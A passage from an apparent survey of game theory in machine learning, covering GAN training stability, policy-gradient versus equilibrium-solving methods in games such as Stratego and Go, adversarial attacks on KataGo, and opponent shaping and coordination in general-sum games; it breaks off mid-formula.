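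The new loss alone doesn't stop the cycling. Suppose the only data point is 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$ and the discriminator multiplies its input by $\psi$. The payoff is a function $f$ of $\psi\theta$, so this is nearly $xy$ again, and under infinitesimal steps $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant. Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared slope of the discriminator, which here is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. If positive real parts now mean moving outwards, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium become

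$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}.$$

Both real parts are negative for any $\gamma > 0$, so play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. On $xy$, this kind of penalty on $y$ alone, with $\gamma = 1$ and steps of 0.1, reduces the distance to the equilibrium from 1 to about 0.008 in 100 steps.

The penalty pulls the discriminator's slope towards a reference value of zero. This doesn't shift the equilibrium, because when the generator matches the data, the best discriminator gives everything the same score and its slope is already zero. The older penalty for Wasserstein GANs pulls the slope towards 1, so it keeps pushing the generator even after it matches the data. This explains why that penalty only narrowed the orbit in the simulation by Daskalakis and colleagues.

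Huang and colleagues extend the proof to general networks, but it still applies only when training starts near an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. It also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, which Berard and colleagues had called unrealistic in earlier proofs of this type.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on images made of three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. When they penalised the slope only on real images, training soon diverged with either loss, although this penalty is enough according to the theorem. Training became stable when they penalised the slope on generated images too. Networks trained with the paired loss then produced all 1,000 combinations, while those trained with the ordinary loss produced only 693.

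They combined the paired loss and both penalties with a modern network design and called the result R3GAN. The table gives its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The comparison leaves out GANs whose discriminators use a network pre-trained on ImageNet, because that pre-training can improve the score without making images look better to people.

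| Images | R3GAN | Best other GAN compared | Best diffusion model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 |

R3GAN produces an image in one pass through the network, while these diffusion models need 35 to 200. On ImageNet, its images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues hadn't yet tested it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

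It's harder to say how much of this success comes from convergence. In shorter training runs on faces, StyleGAN2, the GAN that Huang and colleagues started from, scored 7.52. Without its many special tricks, the score worsened to 12.46. The new loss improved it only to 11.65, and the new network design then brought it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the stable loss allowed them to modernise the design, but most of the measured improvement came from the design.

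Others soon adopted the recipe. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses it to generate images of embryos. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses the same loss and penalties for a GAN in reinforcement learning, but weakens the penalties during training.

### Good images without an equilibrium

Missing the equilibrium does little harm to a GAN whose images are good. Developers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator, so no opponent remains to exploit the generator's weaknesses. Stability matters more, because a run that diverges produces nothing useful. But stability isn't enough, since training with the ordinary loss and both penalties was stable and still left out 307 of the 1,000 digit combinations. Developers have to examine the images themselves for variety as well as quality.

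This counts against the prediction that closeness to equilibrium signals success in every use, although analysing small games helped researchers find better steps and penalties. A poker program is different because it still faces opponents after training, and they can exploit any remaining weakness.

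## Whether game-solving methods win real games

In a two-player zero-sum game such as two-handed poker, a program that plays an equilibrium strategy and takes each side equally often can't lose on average to anyone. Researchers have built several learning methods to approximate such a strategy, and if the one-programme view is right, these methods should produce programs that are hard to beat.

Game-solving methods matter most in imperfect-information games, where players have private information or move at the same time. In poker, a bet with a strong hand earns more if the player also sometimes bets with a weak one, so the best move with one hand depends on the plan for all the others. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies in such games and end up as exploitable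 as a player who always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors.

### Three ways to solve a game

In fictitious play for games with many moves, each player best responds to an opponent who picks one past policy at random before the game and follows it to the end. This opponent plays the average of the past policies, and the exploitability of that average approaches zero over successive rounds. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) adapts the method to large games by training one network to approximate best responses and another to imitate their average.

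Double oracle keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to that list, then adds a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with rock, the first best response is paper. When only rock and paper are available, both players always choose paper, so the method adds scissors. With all three moves on the list, the equilibrium is to play each with probability one third, and no policy can gain against it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the idea to large games by learning the best responses and playing the listed policies against one another to estimate their payoffs.

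Both methods must solve a whole learning problem in every round and may need many rounds. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) avoids this by applying the regret theorem directly. It records a regret for each action in every information state, which is everything a player has observed so far. It typically chooses actions by regret matching, which gives each action a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero.

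Suppose the total regrets for three actions are 3, 1 and −2. The positive regrets add up to 4, so the player chooses the actions with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the actions would earn 0, 2 and 1 in the next round, the player's expected payoff is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. Each regret changes by what its action would have earned minus 0.5, so the new regrets are 2.5, 2.5 and −1.5. In the following round, the player chooses each of the first two actions with probability 0.5. Garrido-Merchán ran regret matching against itself in rock-paper-scissors. The players' moves cycled, but after 20,000 rounds the average strategy was (0.334, 0.329, 0.337), against which a best response gains only 0.008 a round.

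In a longer game, CFR weights each payoff at an information state by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player did everything possible to reach it. The regret is called "counterfactual" because of this assumption about the player. With these weights, low regret in every information state guarantees low regret in the whole game, so in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

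CFR's best-known successes were in poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used forms of it in Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and in Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The theory doesn't cover Pluribus's success, because low regret doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium with six players.

These methods are hard to extend to games with more hidden information. A hold'em player has one of only 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the search techniques that worked in poker need more computation as this number grows. CFR is also awkward to combine with neural networks. The most direct version learns from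 sampled games and corrects for how likely each one was, but this correction makes its estimates noisy. A later version, ESCHER, avoids the correction but must collect data by playing uniformly at random, so its data may include too few of the situations that matter.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and other colleagues published in 2023, needs neither best responses nor averages. At each decision, it replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ with

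$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left\{ \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)}{\eta} \right\}.$$

The first term is the expected payoff, where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ if both players otherwise continue as they do now. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\rho$, the "magnet", which is often uniform. The third is a penalty for moving away from the current policy, so a smaller $\eta$ means smaller steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

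$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

If $\alpha = 0$, this is the multiplicative-weights rule used earlier to prove the minimax theorem. The magnet adds a pull towards $\rho$ that damps the cycling.

Suppose a player currently chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 against an opponent who always plays rock, so the three actions have values 0, 1 and −1. After one step with $\eta = 0.5$ and no magnet, the probabilities become 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha = 0.2$, they become 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13, which is slightly closer to uniform. This small difference accumulates over thousands of steps.

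Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's weights to raise the probability of actions that earned more than expected. The most widely used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), comes from single-agent learning, but Rudolph and colleagues point out that its update does the same three things.

| Purpose | Magnetic mirror descent | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Earn more | Expected value of the action | Credit for actions that did better than expected |
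| Keep the policy random | Penalty for distance from the magnet | Bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness |
| Limit the size of each step | Penalty for distance from the current policy | No further credit once an action's probability has changed by a set fraction |

The entries in the second row are nearly equivalent. With $N$ actions and a uniform magnet, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \ln N - H(\pi)$, where $H$ is the entropy, so penalising the distance is the same as rewarding entropy. The entries in the third row differ more. If the set fraction is 20%, for example, PPO gives no further credit for making an action more likely once its probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

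The theory behind the magnet has gaps. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, the method is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, where players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability then never falls to zero. Developers can remove this bias by gradually weakening the penalty or letting the magnet follow the policy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) states that the convergence results for these fixes cover only particular ways of representing a strategy. Neural networks usually represent strategies differently, yet these methods play large games surprisingly well.

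### Seven thousand training runs

MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a long-held assumption that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat policy gradients in imperfect-information games. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO, a policy gradient method, had looked weak in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned it badly. Magnetic mirror descent had worked with a larger entropy bonus than is normal for single-agent problems, so researchers who took their settings from those problems might have missed the settings that work in these games.

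Testing this required games large enough to be a fair test of neural networks but small enough for a computer to find an exact best response. The researchers chose five and wrote software that calculates exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds. In the dark and phantom games, players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell must choose again in the classical version and loses the turn in the abrupt one.

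| Game | Information states | Average result for the first player at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

Leduc poker, a common test game, has only 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in such a small game depends on learning very precise probabilities for a few situations, while a large game requires good play in situations the program has never seen.

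The comparison covered seven algorithms. NFSP represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle and ESCHER represented CFR. The generic policy gradient methods were PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The seventh was regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), another method that penalises distance from a reference policy. Each algorithm ran three times in every game with each of 50 combinations of settings, making 5,250 runs across the seven algorithms. The five best combinations for each algorithm and game then ran ten more times from fresh random starts, which added 1,750 runs. The 7,000 runs took over 345,000 processor-hours.

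None of the methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR outperformed the generic policy gradient methods. ESCHER did badly in every game. PSRO did badly in three. In Dark Hex, some PSRO runs found an equilibrium, but others with the same settings didn't. NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse. The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well. Direct matches between the trained programs showed a similar pattern.

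Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games resemble one another. They tested only the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. Better settings may lie outside the ranges they searched. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving by then. Because they had predicted the result before tuning the competing algorithms, they published every run and all the code.

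Later evidence mostly agrees with them, with some complications:

- *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) tests several methods on a small takeover auction. PPG's average policy came within 0.0007 of equilibrium, while NFSP's exploitability fell only from 1.83 to 1.16 in 300,000 episodes. But PPO's results varied between runs, and a simpler policy gradient stalled at about 0.37.
- In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), newly trained opponents beat a PSRO policy 97% of the time from one side and 88% from the other, compared with 99% from both for PPO trained as a single player. PPO trained for two players was about as exploitable as PSRO, at 96% and 91%, so the benefit may have come from training against an opponent and not from PSRO itself.
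- *BluffJAX* (2026) pits NFSP against ReBeL, which combines learning with game-solving search, in two-player hold'em. NFSP typically lost despite training on twice as many samples. The experiment shows the strength of search in poker but doesn't test plain PPO.
- *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports lower exploitability for a new version of PSRO. Its test games include Leduc poker and liar's dice with a single three-sided die, so they leave open how it would do on the large games.

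Policy gradient methods have also improved. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* introduces a version with at least 15% lower exploitability than PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent.

### Stratego

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used R-NaD. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* explains that the method learns to play the game with the penalty added, makes the resulting policy the new reference policy, and repeats. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the program reached human expert level in a game whose tree has about $10^{535}$ nodes. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon.

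Sokota and colleagues argue that DeepNash's record on Gravon overstates its strength. Most serious players had left Gravon by the time it played there, and its opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

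Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built, uses a pair of networks that learn by self-play to arrange the pieces and move them. A belief network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples possible positions from its beliefs and plays out each candidate move, using its own network for both sides. It then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the estimated values. Training starts with strong penalties and large updates, then gradually reduces both.

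In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had time to look for a weakness, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and earned an extra $100 for each win. The series is therefore a better test of exploitability than DeepNash's anonymous games, although 20 games is still a small number in which to find a weakness.

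Training Ataraxos took 16 processors for a week and 4 for another four days, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos also learned from about 160 million games, compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion, so the saving didn't come only from faster software. Its training took 208 billion game steps, roughly 20,000 times as many as each run in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues.

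Experiments with the search show how much the penalties matter. The table uses Elo, a rating based on match results.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the pull towards the uniform magnet | 2174 |
| Search without the pull towards the network's own policy | 1733 |

If the search isn't pulled towards the program's own policy, the program plays much worse with search than without it. The search finds moves that work against the network's particular style of play but fail against other opponents. The magnet has a smaller effect on the search, and that effect is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

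The same general design set records in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. Neither is a two-player zero-sum game, so the guarantees that make equilibrium attractive in Stratego can't fully explain the design's success.

### Generals.io

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used even less game theory. In Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The program learned with PPO and an entropy bonus by playing against its current self, with no population of past opponents. It had no human games to copy, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Early training games placed the two bases close together because a program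 that moves at random almost never finds a distant one.

The program trained for seven days on four processors. During two months on the public site, it led all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

Straka and colleagues note that adding a further penalty for moving away from the previous policy would turn their method into magnetic mirror descent. They left it out because training was stable without it. To play games, they also used a moving average of the network's weights, which beat the latest weights by an average of 65 Elo points after the early stages of training. They suspect that the average retains ways of handling opponents that the current network no longer meets. Fictitious play averages past policies for much the same reason, but averaging weights takes almost no extra computation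 and has no comparable guarantee.

Methods closer to the poker programs have also succeeded recently. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, which beat the world's best player at Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Its main advances were in search for imperfect-information games. So search remains valuable during play, even though policy gradients have replaced some game-solving methods in training.

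### Superhuman programs with a fatal weakness

A program that beats strong players can still be exploitable, because exploitability is measured against the opponent that does best against it. The clearest evidence comes from Go. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move, and it is far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

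The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo fails to detect the threat until it is too late. The adversary is otherwise a terrible player. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, so the order of strength is circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. People can learn to use the same trick.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins 97% of its games against KataGo averages 0.94 per game. In a fair game, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 0.94, close to that of a player who always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors, which is 1. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees low exploitability only for idealised versions of self-play that converge to equilibrium.

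*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences for Go programs. The defended programs did well against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat all of them.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from hand-made positions that contain rings, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same defence, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
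| Nine rounds of training an adversary and then the defender | 512 | 81% |
| The same defence, a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The others used variations of the ring. The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move won only 4% when it examined 4,096. But the program had to learn the defence again for each new variation, while a human player, to whom the variations look almost the same, needs to learn it only once.

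The nine rounds of attack and defence resembled double oracle in that each added an approximate best response, but the defender trained mostly against itself and otherwise only against the latest adversary. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many the defender could train against. Changing the network type did not fix the problem, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

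### Was game theory unnecessary?

A sceptic can point out that PPO and entropy bonuses come from single-agent learning, where the bonus encourages exploration. Someone who had never heard of Nash equilibrium could have built the Generals.io program. Garrido-Merchán also observes that the regulariser in R-NaD is the same device that makes mirror descent converge for a single agent. On this view, researchers spent a decade adapting fictitious play, double oracle and CFR to neural networks when a well-tuned general method would have worked as well.

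The sceptic is probably right about training against stored populations and average policies, at least in the games tested so far. The sceptic's case is weaker for regularisation. Rudolph and colleagues gave PPO and PPG the default entropy setting that had worked for magnetic mirror descent, so their "generic" methods already included a lesson from game theory. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the regularisation too quickly brought rapid early gains but left a policy that had lost its randomness, could learn little more and was often easy to exploit. A single agent can usually become predictable without harm once it has finished exploring, but a Stratego player can't, because an opponent can look for patterns in its play and exploit them.

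Game theory also supplied the measure of success. Rudolph and colleagues could compare the seven algorithms fairly only because they could compute best responses, and they used a form of CFR to produce near-equilibrium opponents for the direct matches. In Go, match results alone had not revealed KataGo's weakness. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program also earned their reputations in matches, and a new adversary trained against each program would test it harder than any human champion. If such adversaries succeed, the older methods may become useful again. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's approach might discover attacks like the ring during training and remove the weakness before an opponent finds it.

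## Whether equilibrium is the right aim when interests are mixed

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff. A player can use a strategy from any equilibrium without knowing which one the opponent has chosen, and that strategy guarantees at least that average payoff against any opponent. None of these properties is guaranteed in general-sum games, as the stag hunt shows. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

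| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag earns $4p$ on average and hunting hare always earns 3. Hunting stag is therefore better only if $p$ is above ¾. Joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria, and there is a third in which each hunter picks stag with probability ¾ and earns 3 on average. If one hunter follows the stag equilibrium and the other follows the hare equilibrium, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 3, so hunting stag guarantees no more than 0.

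Learning tends to favour the worse equilibrium. A hunter who knows nothing about the partner and guesses $p = ½$ expects only 2 from stag, so picks hare. Garrido-Merchán analysed learners who make a mistake less often the more points it loses them, and found that at low noise they are at joint hare with probability 0.99995. A hunter who slips out of joint stag loses 1 point, while one who slips out of joint hare loses 3, so mistakes break up joint stag far more often. More data or a larger network would not change this.

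### No-regret learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates, and 1 more if the opponent defects. A player who cooperates in $k$ of $T$ rounds therefore has regret of at least $k$. If average regret approaches zero, so does $k/T$, whatever the opponent does. Two no-regret learners therefore end up defecting in almost every round and earning 1 each. Two players who always cooperated would earn 3 each, but each would have regret of 2 per round.

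This regret compares single moves and holds the opponent's moves fixed. If players choose strategies for the whole repeated game, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With these payoffs, it is a best response to itself if the chance of another round is always at least two thirds. But constant defection is still an equilibrium.

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of learners who adjusted how they responded to the previous round. When both cared only about their own payoff, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and most of the rest in mutual defection. Most pairs cooperated when one learner stayed selfish but the other tried to raise the pair's total payoff while their payoffs were similar, and to narrow the gap when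 they weren't. But in the repeated stag hunt, even two of these fairness-minded learners could get stuck at the worse equilibrium, because neither could raise the total alone.

### Following a shared signal

Players can sometimes do better than in any Nash equilibrium if a shared signal coordinates them. In Garrido-Merchán's version of Chicken, two drivers earn 6 each if both swerve and nothing if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7. Half the time, a mediator tells both drivers to swerve. Otherwise, the mediator tells one driver, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve.

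A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and earns 7 instead of 6 by obeying. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will also swerve with probability two thirds. Obeying then earns $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 4.67$, and going straight earns the same, $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 7$. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over everyone's actions from which no player gains by deviating after seeing their own recommendation. The drivers' combined payoff averages 10.5, compared with at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium.

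Ordinary no-regret learning leads to coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than correlated equilibrium because it rules out only gains from switching to one fixed action before seeing any recommendation. Suppose a signal tells two rock-paper-scissors players to make the same move, chosen at random with equal probability. Both players average zero, and either would still average zero after switching to a fixed move, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will play rock too and could win with paper.

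Players need low swap regret to reach a correlated equilibrium. Swap regret measures how much a player could have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played it, such as playing paper every time they played rock.

Even these weaker targets allow odd behaviour. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) constructed no-regret algorithms whose players choose a strictly dominated action, one that some other action always beats, in every round. This requires several dominated actions with different superior replacements, so that no single fixed action would have done better throughout. It can't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where a single action beats the only dominated one. Low swap regret rules this out, but they also found a six-player game in which play with low swap regret is chaotic, although its averages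 settle down.

Some researchers still aim for Nash equilibrium. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025) trained a regret minimiser to reduce the correlation between players' strategies, since a coarse correlated equilibrium without correlation is a Nash equilibrium. In three-player Leduc poker, the trained minimiser produced the closest approximation to a Nash equilibrium that they knew of. They also note that ordinary regret minimisers often come close in games that nearly break down into zero-sum contests between pairs of players. That may help explain Pluribus's success at six-player poker.

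### Shaping how the other player learns

Opponent shaping takes up the idea, from the game of Up and Down, that a player can teach an opponent. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff as if the opponent were fixed. A LOLA learner asks what its payoff will be after the opponent's next learning step, and takes into account that its own policy affects that step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the players' parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs, the first player's update is

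$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^\top\, \nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_2,$$

where $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ are gradients with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The first two terms are the naive update. In the third, $\nabla_2 V_1$ measures how the opponent's parameters affect the first player's payoff, and $\nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_2$ measures how the first player's parameters change the direction in which the opponent learns. Together they favour policies that teach the opponent to be helpful.

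Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round and pairs of LOLA learners −1.06. The LOLA learners' policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. A separate test paired the two kinds of learner:

| | Naive opponent | LOLA opponent |
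|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A player gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA whichever rule the opponent uses, so both players using LOLA is an equilibrium between learning rules. Finding such equilibria is the aim of Shoham and colleagues' normative agenda.

LOLA assumes its opponent is naive, so when two LOLA learners play each other, both are wrong about their opponent. *COLA* (2022) explains that they behave "arrogantly", each trying to shape the other without adapting to being shaped, and that LOLA can push players away from stable points. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA relies on noisy higher-order derivatives and looks only one step ahead. Later methods such as M-FOS and SHAPER avoid these problems by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game.

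Advantage Alignment needs no second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the player's average. The method replaces the first player's advantage $A^1_t$ at time $t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage, $\gamma$ discounts rounds by their distance in time and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum is positive if the first player has done well recently, in which case the method reinforces actions that help the opponent. If the first player has done badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the opponent. In effect, it builds reciprocity into the learning rule.

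### Shaping beyond small games

Early tests of larger games were still modest. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reduced the original 23 × 15 environment to an 8 × 8 grid, the largest its computing budget allowed. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) went much further by applying Advantage Alignment to language models. It used a disguised prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which lets the players exchange messages. Ordinary reinforcement learning made initially cooperative models greedy in all three games. Advantage Alignment produced higher joint payoffs, and an agent trained this way and then held fixed resisted a new opponent that learned to play against it.

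All three games have two players, and training needs access to both players' rewards, which competing companies might not share. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the method as suitable for more than two agents. For a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier methods, but they left out Advantage Alignment because it failed their checks. The language-model results come from a modified version, so this failure doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to want an independent replication.

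Lee and colleagues trained a network to discover a learning rule that, once training was over, used only the player's own experience. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners facing a player that used this rule came to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds by the end, while that player cooperated in only 16.4%. When the matches were replayed with the player's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learners cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so their cooperation resulted from the way the policy changed and not from the final policy alone. Two copies of the player cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. In Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, the discovered rule was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning and came third of five.

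The evidence for shaping is therefore strong in small repeated games, promising for language models in two-player games, and thin beyond that. Shaping also does not guarantee fairness, since the discovered rule roughly doubled its own reward against naive learners and halved theirs.

Agents may not need explicit shaping to learn to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that see the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half of their games were against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents learned to work out whom they were facing and adapt within a game, but adapting made them open to extortion. The learning agents then learned to extort each other, and this mutual pressure led to cooperation. Agents that met only other learners, or that were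 told whom they faced, ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma.

### Partners from another training run

Even players with identical interests can fail to coordinate if they have learned different conventions. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and build stacks of cards in order, with a limited number of hints about colour or number. Two agents that train together can learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", although the rules don't give it that meaning. An agent from another training run may take the same hint to mean "discard". Agents that trained together are at or near an equilibrium with each other, but not with agents from the other run.

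In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues found that Hanabi agents that scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partner scored under 3 with partners from other training runs. They illustrated the problem with a game with ten levers. Two players earn 1 if both pull the same one of nine identical levers, 0.9 if both pull the tenth, and nothing otherwise. In self-play, a pair settles on one of the nine. Players from separate runs match one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. Pulling the tenth lever earns 0.9 with any partner who reasons the same way, because it is the only lever that stands out.

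Other-play randomly relabels interchangeable things, such as Hanabi's colours, for one partner during training, so that conventions based on arbitrary labels stop working. It raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 15.

Lee and colleagues also paired learners from different training runs and found that they cooperated. But the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma single out mutual cooperation, so this game is a much easier test than Hanabi, where many conventions are equally good.

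### Staying close to human play

People have conventions too, and an agent that plays with people has to follow them. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies to win, but their promises aren't binding. Researchers at Meta trained an agent entirely by self-play and found it superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, which suggests that Diplomacy has several equilibria and that the agent had learned one that people don't use.

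Meta's later agents therefore chose a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau),$$

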